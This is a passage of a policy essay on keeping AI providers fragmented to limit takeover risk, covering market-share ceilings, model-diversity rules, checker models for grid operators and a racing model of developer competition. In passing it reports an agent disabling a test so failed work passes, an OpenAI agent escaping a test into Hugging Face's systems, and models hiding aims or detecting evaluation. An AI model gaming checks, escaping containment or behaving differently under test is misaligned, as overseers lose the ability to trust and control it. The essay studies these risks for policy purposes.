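| Total | 191 | 293 | 191 |
| Development budget of each | 34 | 34 | 17 |

Doubling the number of developers raises the total in the middle column by about 54% rather than 100%, because customers send the same number of queries however many companies answer them. Serving would cost somewhat more in practice, since six companies need more spare capacity than three. The extra $102.5 billion is a large sum, but much less than the industry's other spending. The OECD puts capital spending by the five largest US technology firms at $400 billion in 2025, with a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

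In the right-hand column, nobody spends more, and each developer has half the money. If the cost of reaching a given ability still halves every eight months, each would reach it about eight months later than a developer with a full budget. This delay is approximate, because the halving estimate dates from before reinforcement learning became so important.

Customers alone seem unlikely to pay for six full budgets. According to 岳, the three leaders received $122.7 billion from businesses. Split evenly among six developers, that is about $20 billion each, less than the $34 billion each would spend on development, before the cost of serving customers. Consumer subscriptions would help, and the market is growing quickly, but for now the additional developers would depend on investors or governments. A share limit could reserve customers for them and still leave them with too little revenue to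 stay at the frontier.

### What a share limit would count

To enforce a share limit, a regulator would define a sector, collect reports on which models its organisations use, calculate each provider's share and act when a share exceeded the limit. Delegation Risk Framework compares such limits to banking rules that cap a bank's exposure to any one borrower or trading partner. It gives sample limits, from 30% for critical infrastructure to 40% for finance, but does not specify whether they apply to each organisation or to the whole sector.

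If the 30% ceiling applied to each organisation, every power company would need at least four providers, which a small company could hardly manage. If it applied to the whole sector, each company could use a single provider as long as at least four served the sector. A sector-wide ceiling keeps rivals in business, but any one power station might still depend entirely on one model. It also permits a fairly concentrated market, since three providers with 30% each and a fourth with 10% would score 2,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, well above the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

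The regulator would then have to decide how to measure a provider's share, and that choice affects which company exceeds the limit. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, surveyed companies about the main platform they use to run AI agents, and 162 named one. The leading companies rank in a very different order by this measure than by spending.

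| What is counted | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on direct access to models (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Companies' main platform for AI agents (Marshall) | 11% | 33% | 24% |

Anthropic's share is far above a 30% ceiling when measured by spending, but it could almost triple before reaching that ceiling when measured by platform. OpenAI's share is slightly over the ceiling by both measures. Neither survey was limited to critical sectors, so a regulator couldn't simply adopt these figures.

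Spending is the easiest measure to audit, but it mostly reflects a few heavy users. Kharazian found that, in Ramp's data, 1% of businesses, largely technology and finance companies backed by venture capital, supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. Spending can also exclude models that businesses use without paying the developer. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing for its customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

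Counting queries or tokens would include Airbnb's use, but it would give the most weight to whatever produces the most text. On OpenRouter, open-weight models handled 78% of tokens in late November 2026, while closed models received nearly three-quarters of spending. Neither figure measures who controls anything important. A power company might send 95% of its queries to a model that answers customers' emails and 5% to another that decides which lines to disconnect in a storm.

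The relevant measure for preventing takeover is the share of critical functions that a provider's models control. A regulator would have to list those functions for each sector and decide how to weight them, for example by the number of homes that would lose power if the model failed or turned against its users. This would be slow and open to lobbying, but the result would measure the danger, which a provider's revenue does not.

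### Who counts as the provider

"Provider" is harder to define for open-weight models than for a partnership such as Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenRouter counted 131 companies that run models for customers, up from 78 a year earlier, and many of them offer the same models. If the law counts the company that runs the model as the provider, one model could serve an entire sector through four hosts without any host exceeding a 30% ceiling.

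If the law counts the developer instead, Moonshot might exceed the ceiling because of users it has no dealings with. It couldn't bring its share down, because it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The ceiling would therefore have to apply to the organisations that use the model. For example, a regulator would have to bar a water company from adopting a free model because too many other water companies already use it.

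### When the best provider reaches the ceiling

Suppose the provider with the best diagnostic model already serves 35% of hospitals, the sample ceiling for healthcare, and another hospital wants to join. The provider must turn it away or drop an existing customer. Since a lower price can't win it more hospitals, the provider has a reason to charge its existing customers more, as companies protected by quotas often do. A hospital it turns away has to use a worse model, so its patients get worse diagnoses. A regulator could auction the right to use the capped model or gradually reduce the shares of the largest users, but some hospitals would still go without the model.

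A provider can also exceed the ceiling because a competitor closes. If four providers each have 25% of a sector and one closes, each of the other three would need a third of the sector to cover its work. Under a 30% ceiling, they may legally serve only 90% together, so a tenth of the sector has no lawful supplier. A sector with five equal providers could still be fully served after losing one, but not after losing two.

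This matters most if people discover that a provider's model is misaligned and switch it off, which is the emergency that fragmentation is supposed to make survivable. The provider's rivals would have to take over its work at once. The law would need to suspend the ceiling for them, and the three remaining providers would each need a third more computing capacity than they normally use. Without a duty to keep that extra capacity in reserve, a share limit would leave rivals unable to help. Customers also need time to switch. The food-delivery company DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months, according to IANS.

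A softer law would let a provider exceed the share limit in exchange for extra duties. The Delegation Risk Framework suggests treating a provider as systemically important if it has more than 30% of a critical sector, more than 100 major institutions depending on it, or over $10 billion in AI revenue. Such a provider would have to carry more insurance, make switching easier and prepare a plan for its own failure. Hospitals could keep using the best model, but the law would leave one provider in control of most of a sector, which a share limit is meant to prevent.

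### A small share of the market can hide a very capable AI

A share limit restricts how much work a provider's models do, but not how capable they are. The developer of the most powerful AI might have 10% of the market. If it used that AI only inside the company, the AI's market share would be zero.

Frontier developers hold stronger models than they release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached their published scores earlier with private models, so the 93-day lag between publicly available models understates how far open-weight models trail the best model in existence. If a developer tested a model privately for three months before releasing it, an open-weight model that seemed three months behind would be six months behind. The OECD adds that developers may offer their most capable models only to selected customers, which gives those customers an advantage too.

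A ceiling on market share therefore addresses takeover through gradual control of the economy. It does little about an AI that could take over from a single data centre, which Cotra considers possible. It might make that danger slightly worse, because a developer that had reached its ceiling might use its spare chips to train a stronger model or speed up its own research. Limiting what AIs can do would require different rules, such as reporting requirements for models that developers use internally or approval for very large training runs.

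### Dependence on Chinese open-weight models

Most of the serious alternatives to the American leaders come from China. 岳 reports that Chinese models received 89% of what US businesses spent on open models, and Kimi alone received 61%. Meta's Llama, the most popular American open model, received 7%. Open models account for only 4% of total model spending in Menlo's figures, so the Chinese share of the total is less than 4%. Their actual use is much larger because they can be downloaded for free.

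In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, called for restrictions on Chinese open-weight AI models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) covers their report, in which they recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairs fear a repeat of the experience with Huawei. Small American carriers kept buying its cheap telephone equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. The chairs also argue that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.

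That last argument applies to misaligned AI from any country, since nobody can yet rule out hidden aims in American models either. A Chinese model running a small part of a sector could even be useful for fragmentation, because its flaws might differ from those of American models. But a government that expected war or sabotage would have good reason to keep it out of power stations, even if it were a useful backup.

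The two policies would conflict in practice. A 30% ceiling requires at least four providers, or five if the sector must be able to lose one. Without the Chinese developers, an American power company would choose among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI and the makers of American open-weight models, the best of which is about six months behind. That is probably enough to satisfy the rule, but it leaves little margin if a developer failed or two merged. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have reduced the choice further.

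### Public supply and the danger of a bust

Governments could themselves pay for additional suppliers. Garbarino and Moolenaar want the United States to build up its own open-weight models. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders in November 2026 that the EU plans seven large AI computing centres, called "gigafactories", for about €30 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua.

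The gigafactories would supply computing power, so they would add a model lineage only if someone used them to train a new model from scratch. The funding is also modest by the standards of frontier development. Each centre would cost just over €4 billion to build, while each developer in the example above spends $34 billion a year developing models.

A smaller public model is clearly possible. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, training data and code. A regulator could check that model's ancestry, which it can't do for most open-weight models because their developers don't publish the data. But a transparent model far behind the leading models could replace them only in simpler work. Goldstein and Salib doubt that publicly funded developers would succeed at the frontier, because private investors already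 provide enormous sums and everyone competes for the same few researchers.

Their doubt depends on private investment continuing. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like the railroad crashes could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. American railroads had three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, according to Fortune (2026), and construction spending peaked in the early 1870s at nearly 5% of GDP. In AI, the companies most at risk would be those that rely on investors to cover their development costs. Google can fund its models from its other businesses, and could buy a failed rival's chips and hire its staff.

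Merger control might block such a purchase, but it can't make an insolvent developer train another model. A government that wanted to preserve the developer's lineage would have to find it a new owner or fund it directly, probably while tax revenues were falling. Open-weight models would survive more easily. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests they could be the useful assets a crash leaves behind, much as railways outlasted the companies that built them. People could keep running the downloaded weights after the developer closed, but without new training the models would soon fall further behind those of the remaining companies.

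## Rules requiring different models in critical infrastructure

A model-diversity rule would apply to each power company or hospital separately, unlike a sector-wide share limit. Such rules have little track record in AI, but engineers and regulators have tried or proposed something similar for desktop computers, nuclear reactors, airliners and a cryptocurrency.

### A ceiling on Windows

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance had become a threat to national security. Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002, so a worm that could infect one computer could infect nearly all of them. The Nimda and Slammer worms had recently spread this way. The paper also argued that backup computers protect against random faults, but not against an attack that can reach all of them and exploit a weakness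 they share.

"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in a government. It also called for Microsoft to publish its interfaces, because organisations couldn't leave Windows while their documents and email depended on it. It argued that splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company would be "of little value", since each would inherit a monopoly.

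Geer and colleagues thought the 50% ceiling would make monoculture risk moot, but offered no calculation to support that figure. If two operating systems each ran half of an industry's computers, a worm that infected only one system could still stop half of them. An attacker could also combine attacks on both. The Nimda worm had already used five separate weaknesses to spread.

According to Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* (2003), a trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors published the report. Geer's employer, the security company @Stake, said it had not approved the report, and Geer left the company. MCPmag's *Does Microsoft's "Monopoly" Threaten Computing?* (2003) described the report as off target and as piling on. A more serious objection is that Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw six months before the Slammer worm exploited it, and installing the fix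 would have been far cheaper than replacing half the computers. Geer and colleagues had already argued that operators of critical systems can't install fixes casually, because fixes often cause new faults.

The ceiling did not become American law. Microsoft instead added some diversity inside Windows. Windows Vista placed parts of the program at random positions in memory, so an attack that worked on one copy would often fail on the next. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Geer saw this as "total vindication" but thought the risks of the monoculture remained. Random placement puts almost no burden on users, but every copy still shares any mistake in the program's logic.

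The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 supported the argument about monoculture more than it supported the proposed ceiling. A faulty update from the security company disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals, while Macs and Linux machines kept working. But a ceiling on operating systems would not have applied to CrowdStrike's product.

### Backup systems in nuclear reactors

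The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a binding diversity rule and loosened it 30 years later. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling. It has several identical channels in case one breaks, but if they all run the same software, one programming error can disable them all at once.

In 1993, the Commission told applicants to examine how each possible common-cause failure would affect the plant during each accident the plant had to withstand. If a failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different way to perform that function, one unlikely to fail for the same reason. The backup equipment had to be of good quality but didn't need the main system's safety grade. Operators also needed separate displays and controls to run the most critical functions by hand.

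The nuclear industry objected to the cost. *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations* (Campbell, 2022), written for the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, argued that second systems required so much extra equipment, engineering and maintenance that plants were keeping obsolete controls. One utility had installed digital controls outside its safety systems and reported between 74% and 95% fewer emergency shutdowns linked to those controls. These figures come from an interested party and one utility, but they show how a diversity rule could reduce safety by delaying better equipment.

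Campbell also pointed out that mistaken requirements were the leading contributor to the nuclear events researchers had studied. If engineers build two systems to the same wrong requirement, both will do the wrong thing and still pass their tests. Two AI models can fail the same way if an operator gives them the same faulty instructions.

The Commission's staff agreed that applicants should be able to rely on measures other than diversity, and proposed this in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022). The NRC's advisory committee called the approach reasonable, and the Commission approved a version in 2023. The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* lets an applicant show that good design prevents a shared failure, that the plant can limit the damage, or that the failure adds little risk. The applicant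 must still provide a diverse backup if the failure is a significant risk and the applicant can't show that other measures are adequate.

Dorman explained that engineers had too little experience to estimate how often digital systems would fail from a shared cause, so the staff would not accept a claim that careful design had made such a failure rare in the most important systems. Applicants could instead assume a pessimistic probability and calculate the consequences. Suppose an emergency occurs once in 100 years and the applicant assumes that a shared fault disables the protection system in one emergency out of 1,000. An unprotected emergency would then occur once in 100,000 years. If operators could take over by hand nine times out of ten, that would fall to once in a million years. The applicant does not need to know the fault's true probability to compare this result with the risk the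 regulator tolerates.

The industry also wanted more flexibility on manual controls, but the staff refused to make the general requirement depend on risk calculations. Without separate controls, nobody could operate the critical functions if the digital system failed. The final policy permits a different approach only if the plant's design is comparably safe.

Dorman wrote that applicants had used the 1993 policy successfully, but this is limited evidence because American plants had put few digital controls in their safety systems. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposes a regulation that would require designers only to address common-cause failures, leaving the methods to guidance. Data remain scarce, and in June 2026 the NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control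 System Reliability* was still recommending that the agency consider adding digital failures to its regular databases. An AI regulator would start with far less data.

### Flight computers built by different teams

Airliner certification rules set a safety target and let manufacturers choose how to meet it. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, in practice about once in a billion flight hours. No single fault may cause such a failure. Manufacturers turned to dissimilar computers partly because they could not show that one piece of software was that reliable.

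The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has two main types of flight-control computer, with different processors and software from different suppliers. Either type can keep the aircraft under control. Boeing gave each of the 777's three main flight computers three different processors. It also planned to have separate teams write the software, but the teams asked Boeing so many questions about the specification that they were no longer independent. Boeing settled for one program, compiled separately for each processor.

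Modern airliners are extremely safe, though nobody can say how much of that safety comes from dissimilar computers. Dissimilar computers do not protect against a mistake in a design they share. In October 2008, a faulty sensor unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings, and the flight computers twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. All three primary computers used the same method of filtering the readings, and the method's designers had not foreseen that pattern of errors. Diversity can also add risks. According to Campbell, aviation experts have found that the complexity of diverse systems contributed to errors that led to accidents.

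### Ethereum's one-third and two-thirds thresholds

Ethereum, a blockchain that records cryptocurrency transactions, relies on its operators to voluntarily run different software. They choose among several programs, called clients, that separate teams wrote to the same specification. Participants called validators put up deposits and vote on new blocks of transactions. A block becomes final, or practically irreversible, when validators with two-thirds of the deposits approve it.

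This voting rule determines how much of the network can safely depend on one client. If a client used by more than a third of validators stops working, the others can't reach two-thirds and the network stops finalising transactions. If a client used by more than two-thirds has a bug that accepts an invalid block, its users can finalise that block on their own. *Client diversity*, on Ethereum's website, therefore advises keeping every client below 33%. *finalize invalid block* stresses that the second kind of failure has never happened on the main network.

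A bug tested this arrangement on 4 December 2025. Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems* describes how nearly all computers running its client, Prysm, became overloaded because they repeatedly reconstructed old records to check certain out-of-date votes. Over about four and a half hours, the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, and validators lost about 382 ether in rewards. Participation fell as low as 75%, eight percentage points above the two-thirds threshold. *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025) confirms that the network never stopped finalising.

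Diversity had worked less well in May 2023. Prysm then had about a third of the network, but participation fell to 40% one day and 31% the next because the same kind of vote also overloaded Teku, a client from a different team. Finalisation stopped for about 25 minutes and then for about an hour. A third client, Lighthouse, kept working because it discarded those votes. Prysm's developers admitted that this was the better choice that day, but said it would have made matters worse if the network had split into rival versions. Picking the best client in advance would therefore have required knowing which emergency would come.

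Despite these warnings, Ethereum's validators have not followed its advice on client diversity. *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* (Data Always, 2025) examined requests to one service that passes blocks to validators. Between January and December 2025, the share of blocks from validators using only Lighthouse rose from 26% to 39%, or 45% after excluding blocks for which the service had no data. Another estimate put Lighthouse above 56%. A serious bug in Lighthouse could therefore have stopped finalisation.

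An Ethereum validator that votes for conflicting versions of the chain loses part of its deposit, and it loses more if many others do the same. This should give operators a reason to avoid the most popular client, but they may think a shared failure too unlikely to justify giving up a better or more familiar program, much like the hiring firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. If penalties built into the software have not kept the leading client below a one-third share, a voluntary code for AI users probably won't do better.

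### What regulators now ask of AI users

Financial regulators have gone furthest in addressing dependence on technology suppliers, but their rules mostly require firms to assess and manage it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm must keep a register of its technology contracts. Before it signs one for an important function, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and it needs a plan for leaving. The Act allows a firm to adopt a strategy of using several suppliers but doesn't require it.

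European authorities also supervise the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named 19, including the large American cloud companies. In Britain, the Treasury can designate critical suppliers, which must then test their resilience and report serious incidents to the financial regulators. Neither regime requires a bank to use two different AI models. A hundred banks could each conclude that their dependence on the same model was manageable, even though a flaw in it would affect all of them at once.

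The IMF's *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026) identifies shared dependence on a few cloud, data and model providers as the main systemic risk. It recommends that authorities map these dependencies across the financial system, set minimum standards for key providers and plan for outages that hit many firms together. Mapping would show regulators shared dependencies that individual banks can't see, but it wouldn't require them to use different models.

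Other recent documents on AI and finance are warnings or advice:

- In May 2026, the IMF warned that reliance on a few digital platforms and cloud providers could spread the damage from one weakness across several sectors (Pakistan Today's *IMF warns AI powered cyberattacks could threaten global financial stability* (2026)).
- Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, add that AI speeds up the discovery of such weaknesses, which makes shared infrastructure more dangerous.
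- The ESRB's *AI and systemic risk* (2025), from the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers, examines how AI could endanger financial stability and what regulators and supervisors might do about it. It is advisory and binds nobody.
- Canadian securities regulators warned that heavy reliance on a few AI models could make markets more volatile and assets harder to trade, according to Lexpert's *Rising AI use may impact financial stability*.

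Government purchasing rules also focus on making it easier to switch vendors. A White House memorandum of April 2025 tells federal agencies to avoid costly dependence on one AI vendor, partly through contract terms that let them move their data and models elsewhere. An agency can still comply while using one model for everything. Of these rules, only the nuclear policy can compel an operator to install something different, and only when other measures fall short.

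### A grid operator with two models

Suppose a law required an electricity grid operator to use two different AI models to decide which power stations to start and which lines to connect. The operator could comply in at least three ways, which protect against different failures.

| Use of the second model | Failure it covers | Main cost | If the models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | The main model stops, or staff switch it off | Keeping the standby ready and practising the switch | Nobody notices, because only one is working |
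| Checker | The main model proposes a harmful action that the checker recognises | Running the checker on each decision, delays and false alarms | The action waits for a person or a preset rule |
| Separate regions | A flaw in one model affects the whole grid | Two sets of software and training, and perhaps a weaker model in one region | The regions may work against each other at the border |

A standby model is the cheapest protection against an outage. If each model is unavailable for 10 hours a year and their outages are independent, both are down at once for about 40 seconds a year. If a tenth of the outages have a shared cause, such as a failure at a common data centre, both are down for about an hour. A standby also gives people a replacement if they discover that the main model is misaligned, but it won't help them discover the misalignment. The operator could run the standby in the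 background and compare its decisions with the main model's, but that would cost nearly as much as using it as a checker.

A separate checker could catch a harmful action before it happened. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) recommends this separation for scientific computing, so that whatever proposes an action is not the only thing that approves and audits it. For example, an AI agent told to rescue a failed physics simulation might get it to finish by switching off the test that shows the results are wrong. People can't check every step themselves. When an OpenAI agent escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems, it performed roughly 17,600 actions over several days.

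DeBardeleben would match the controls to how much an action can change and how hard it is to undo. A grid operator could follow that advice by sending only major actions to the checker, but would still have to decide what happens when the models disagree. Shutting down is usually a safe response to doubt at a nuclear reactor, but a grid often has no safe response. Cutting off a line might black out a hospital, while leaving it connected in a storm might start a fire.

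Dividing the grid into regions avoids this problem for most decisions, because only one model makes the decisions in each region. But a failure in one region can spread to connected regions. In August 2003, a failure that began in Ohio, where alarm software had silently stopped working, spread and cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

Grid engineers could use the largest sudden loss the grid can survive to calculate how much supply each model may control. Operators in continental Europe hold reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. Peak demand is roughly 400,000 megawatts, so a model that could disconnect everything it controlled at once would have to control less than 1% of supply. No realistic number of model lineages could meet that limit. Giving each region a different model can protect against bad decisions that build up slowly, but the grid would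 also need other protection against sudden sabotage.

The best backup for a grid may be something simpler than an AI model. Devices called protective relays already disconnect a line when the current becomes dangerous, regardless of commands from the control room. An ordinary program could block any action that would overload the network. These safeguards cannot plan a day's electricity supply, but they share no training data with a language model. Manual control has even less in common with one, provided that staff still practise it. A law requiring two AI models might spend money on a second model when the money would do more good elsewhere, whereas the nuclear policy accepts either an automatic or a manual backup.

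### When a weaker second model makes things worse

A checker needs to be competent as well as different from the main model. Suppose the main model proposes 10,000 major actions a year, of which 100 would be harmful. A good checker flags 70 of the harmful actions and 1% of the sound ones, for a total of 169 alarms, and staff investigate each one properly. A weak checker flags 40 of the harmful actions and 10% of the sound ones. This produces 1,030 alarms, with about 25 false alarms for each real one, so staff lose patience and approve half of the flagged actions without looking.

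Delays also do harm. Suppose one in 30 of the sound actions that a checker flags is so urgent that delaying it does as much harm as taking a harmful action.

| Per year | No checker | Good checker | Weak checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that go ahead | 100 | 30 | 80 |
| Harmful delays | 0 | 3 | 33 |
| Total | 100 | 33 | 113 |

With these invented numbers, the weak checker is worse than no checker, even though it catches 40 harmful actions that the main model missed. A standby can also lower safety if it is so much weaker that staff hesitate to switch to it. In the regional arrangement, people in the weaker model's region bear the loss every day in return for protection against a rare disaster.

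A sensible rule would therefore set a minimum standard for the second model. It would also require a comparison between the pair and the best single model, because in the programming tests described earlier, several attempts by one good model sometimes did better than a mixture. If the pair performed no better than the single model on any failure that mattered, the regulator could waive the duty to use two models.

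### Defining and testing difference

Given the evidence on shared errors, a rule that only counted providers or model lineages could miss many shared failures. A rule could instead require models that fail on different occasions, but that is hard to demonstrate.

Rare failures need an enormous number of tests. If two models fail together with probability *p* on each test, the chance of seeing no joint failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, a regulator would need that chance to be no more than 5%:

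*n* ≈ 3/*p*

The regulator would need about 30,000 varied tests without a joint failure to show that the models fail together less than once in 10,000 decisions, and about three million to show a rate below one in a million. A simulator could generate that many grid emergencies, but the results would apply only to the kinds of emergency its designers had imagined. They would be weak evidence about whether the models have hidden aims, especially if the models could tell they were being tested.

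A regulator could instead borrow a method from nuclear regulation and require the grid operator to show what would happen if both models issued harmful commands at the same moment. If relays and manual control could limit the damage to a short local blackout, the operator might not need a second model. Otherwise, it would have to add a backup and explain why the backup was unlikely to fail for the same reason. Tests of joint failure would still help the operator reject pairs of models that were obviously alike.

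The tests would have to cover the whole system as well as the models. Two unrelated models that receive a false reading from the same sensor may make the same mistake, as the Qantas computers did. An operator could write separate instructions for each model and supply each with separate measurements, at considerable expense. Boeing's experience suggests that even separate teams will lose their independence if they keep consulting the same people about what the instructions mean.

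Updates can also introduce bugs or make the models more alike. The Prysm bug arrived in a new version that had run on test networks for a month without failing. Two models that differed in January could be much alike by June if both developers used the same teacher model in between. A rule could require a new test after each major update and forbid the operator to update both models at once. The operator could then switch to the unchanged model if something went wrong.

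A regulator that tests whether models differ should also keep its test questions secret and replace them often. Otherwise developers would train their models to pass, which could make the models more alike.

### Compliance on paper

A grid operator might satisfy the law by paying for a second model and never using it. It might send the second model thousands of trivial questions to make usage look balanced, or buy two products that contain the same open-weight model under different names. It might also prefer a checking model that approves everything, because that would cause no delays.

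Something like this happens on Ethereum without intent to deceive. Some validators use software that spreads their work over several machines, so that one failure won't stop them, and those machines can run different clients. Data Always looked at blocks from validators that advertised such software, and in 38% of the blocks for which it had data, it could see only one client in use. Another popular tool hides which client a validator runs, so even on a public network nobody can measure diversity exactly. A regulator relying on companies' own descriptions of their AI systems would probably know less about how diverse those systems are.

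Inspectors could learn more from what the second model does. They could order the operator to run the grid on its standby model for a day, at short notice and in mild weather. They could mix harmful proposals into those the checker reviews in a simulator and count how many it stopped. They could also check how often staff overruled it, since a checker whose objections never changed a decision would add expense without improving safety. These inspections would need skilled staff, and a botched exercise on a live grid could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent.

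### Starting with information

A government could introduce a diversity rule in stages. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) proposes starting with transparency about how developers train their models and what they train them to do. Regulators would then monitor how similar the models were becoming. Governments would encourage difference only in the third stage, for example by subsidising specialised models trained on less common data or by limiting the dominance of individual models.

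Hodel and West studied how models gradually lose accuracy and variety when they learn from text written by other models. They divided a fixed body of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its share. Each copy then generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among the copies again for training. They repeated this for ten rounds and measured performance by how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

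A single model did best at first because it had all the data. Averaged over ten rounds, a group of four models did best, and when Hodel and West used a larger version of the model, the best number of models rose to 16. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round narrowed the differences, but several models still did better than one.

The experiment only indirectly supports a rule for power grids. The models had at most a few hundred million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and predicting text is very different from controlling equipment. Dividing the data to make the models diverse also made each one worse at the start. An infrastructure operator can't accept several years of poorer service for a benefit that may come later.

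The order of the stages is useful even if the experiment doesn't carry over. Financial regulators' registers of suppliers already cover part of the first stage. An energy regulator could begin by asking each grid operator which models can send commands to equipment, what those models are derived from, and how long the operator could keep the power on without them. It could then test the most common pairs of models for joint failures. A requirement to install a second system could start with operators that could keep the power on for only a few minutes without their models.

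## Whether competition between developers makes AI less safe

Model-diversity rules and share limits can work only if there are several developers to choose from. But developers that compete for the same customers may release models sooner and test them less. If they do, a law that preserved competition would make each system more dangerous, contrary to premise 6 of the safety argument.

### A model of the race

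*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this danger as a simple game in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of precautions, *s*, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its score is its capability minus its precautions. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

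Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* measures the "enmity" between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's safe success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so the cut brings an expected gain of *εse*/*µ*. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but that matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The expected loss is therefore *ε*/*n*. The teams settle where the gain equals the loss:

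*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. Adding teams makes each one less likely to win, so each has less reason to worry about the danger of its own AI, while the benefit of moving faster stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives results from their formulas for three and six teams, with *e* set to 0.5. When *µ* is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as it would by going from the least capable to the most capable. When *µ* is 6, capability matters much more than dropping precautions.

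| Chance of disaster if teams know | 3 teams, *µ* = 1 | 6 teams, *µ* = 1 | 3 teams, *µ* = 6 | 6 teams, *µ* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 63% | 76% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Everyone's | 53% | 72% | 12% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of six teams is rarely weak.

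Information also makes the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its precautions equal its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With *e* at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows precautions of 0.8, but a lead of 0.2 allows only 0.4. This case is probably the closest to today's industry, because developers publish their test scores. Fast followers that keep prices down may therefore also reduce the leader's precautions by narrowing its lead.

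Every team would gain from an agreement to take full precautions. With six teams, *µ* at 1 and no information, each team's expected payoff is about 0.19 in the race and 0.58 under the agreement. But if one team secretly cuts its precautions by a fifth while the others comply, its chance of winning rises from 17% to 37% and its expected payoff from 0.58 to 0.61, so the agreement won't last unless the teams can check on one another.

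Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and encouraging teams to merge, but merger law exists partly to stop rivals from merging.

### What the result depends on

In the game, the only downside of precautions is that they slow a team down, so a team with no rivals would take every precaution. A real monopolist might still skimp on them to save money. The teams in the game also know exactly how dangerous their AI is. No real developer does, so a monopolist might also skimp because it underestimated the danger.

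The game also has only one winner, whereas fragmentation requires many AIs to operate at once. If second place is still valuable, a team loses less when a rival wins, which has the same effect as lower enmity. With six teams, *µ* at 1 and no information, reducing *e* from 0.5 to 0.1 is enough for every team to take full precautions. Fragmentation might therefore weaken the race it seems to intensify, provided it makes second place valuable. People would still face the higher chance that at least one of several systems is misaligned.

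Armstrong and colleagues leave out customers, regulators and small accidents that warn everyone before a large one. Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for the AI industry. The percentages show whether each factor raises or lowers risk, but a regulator can't use them to judge whether a sixth developer would add much risk.

### How rivals can make each other more careful

Customers can leave a provider whose models are unreliable, so precautions may win back some of the business lost to delay. The racing model can represent this by reducing how far each unit of precaution sets a team back. Halving that setback has the same effect as doubling *µ*. With six teams and no information, it lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 33%. If precautions don't set a team back, racing adds no danger.

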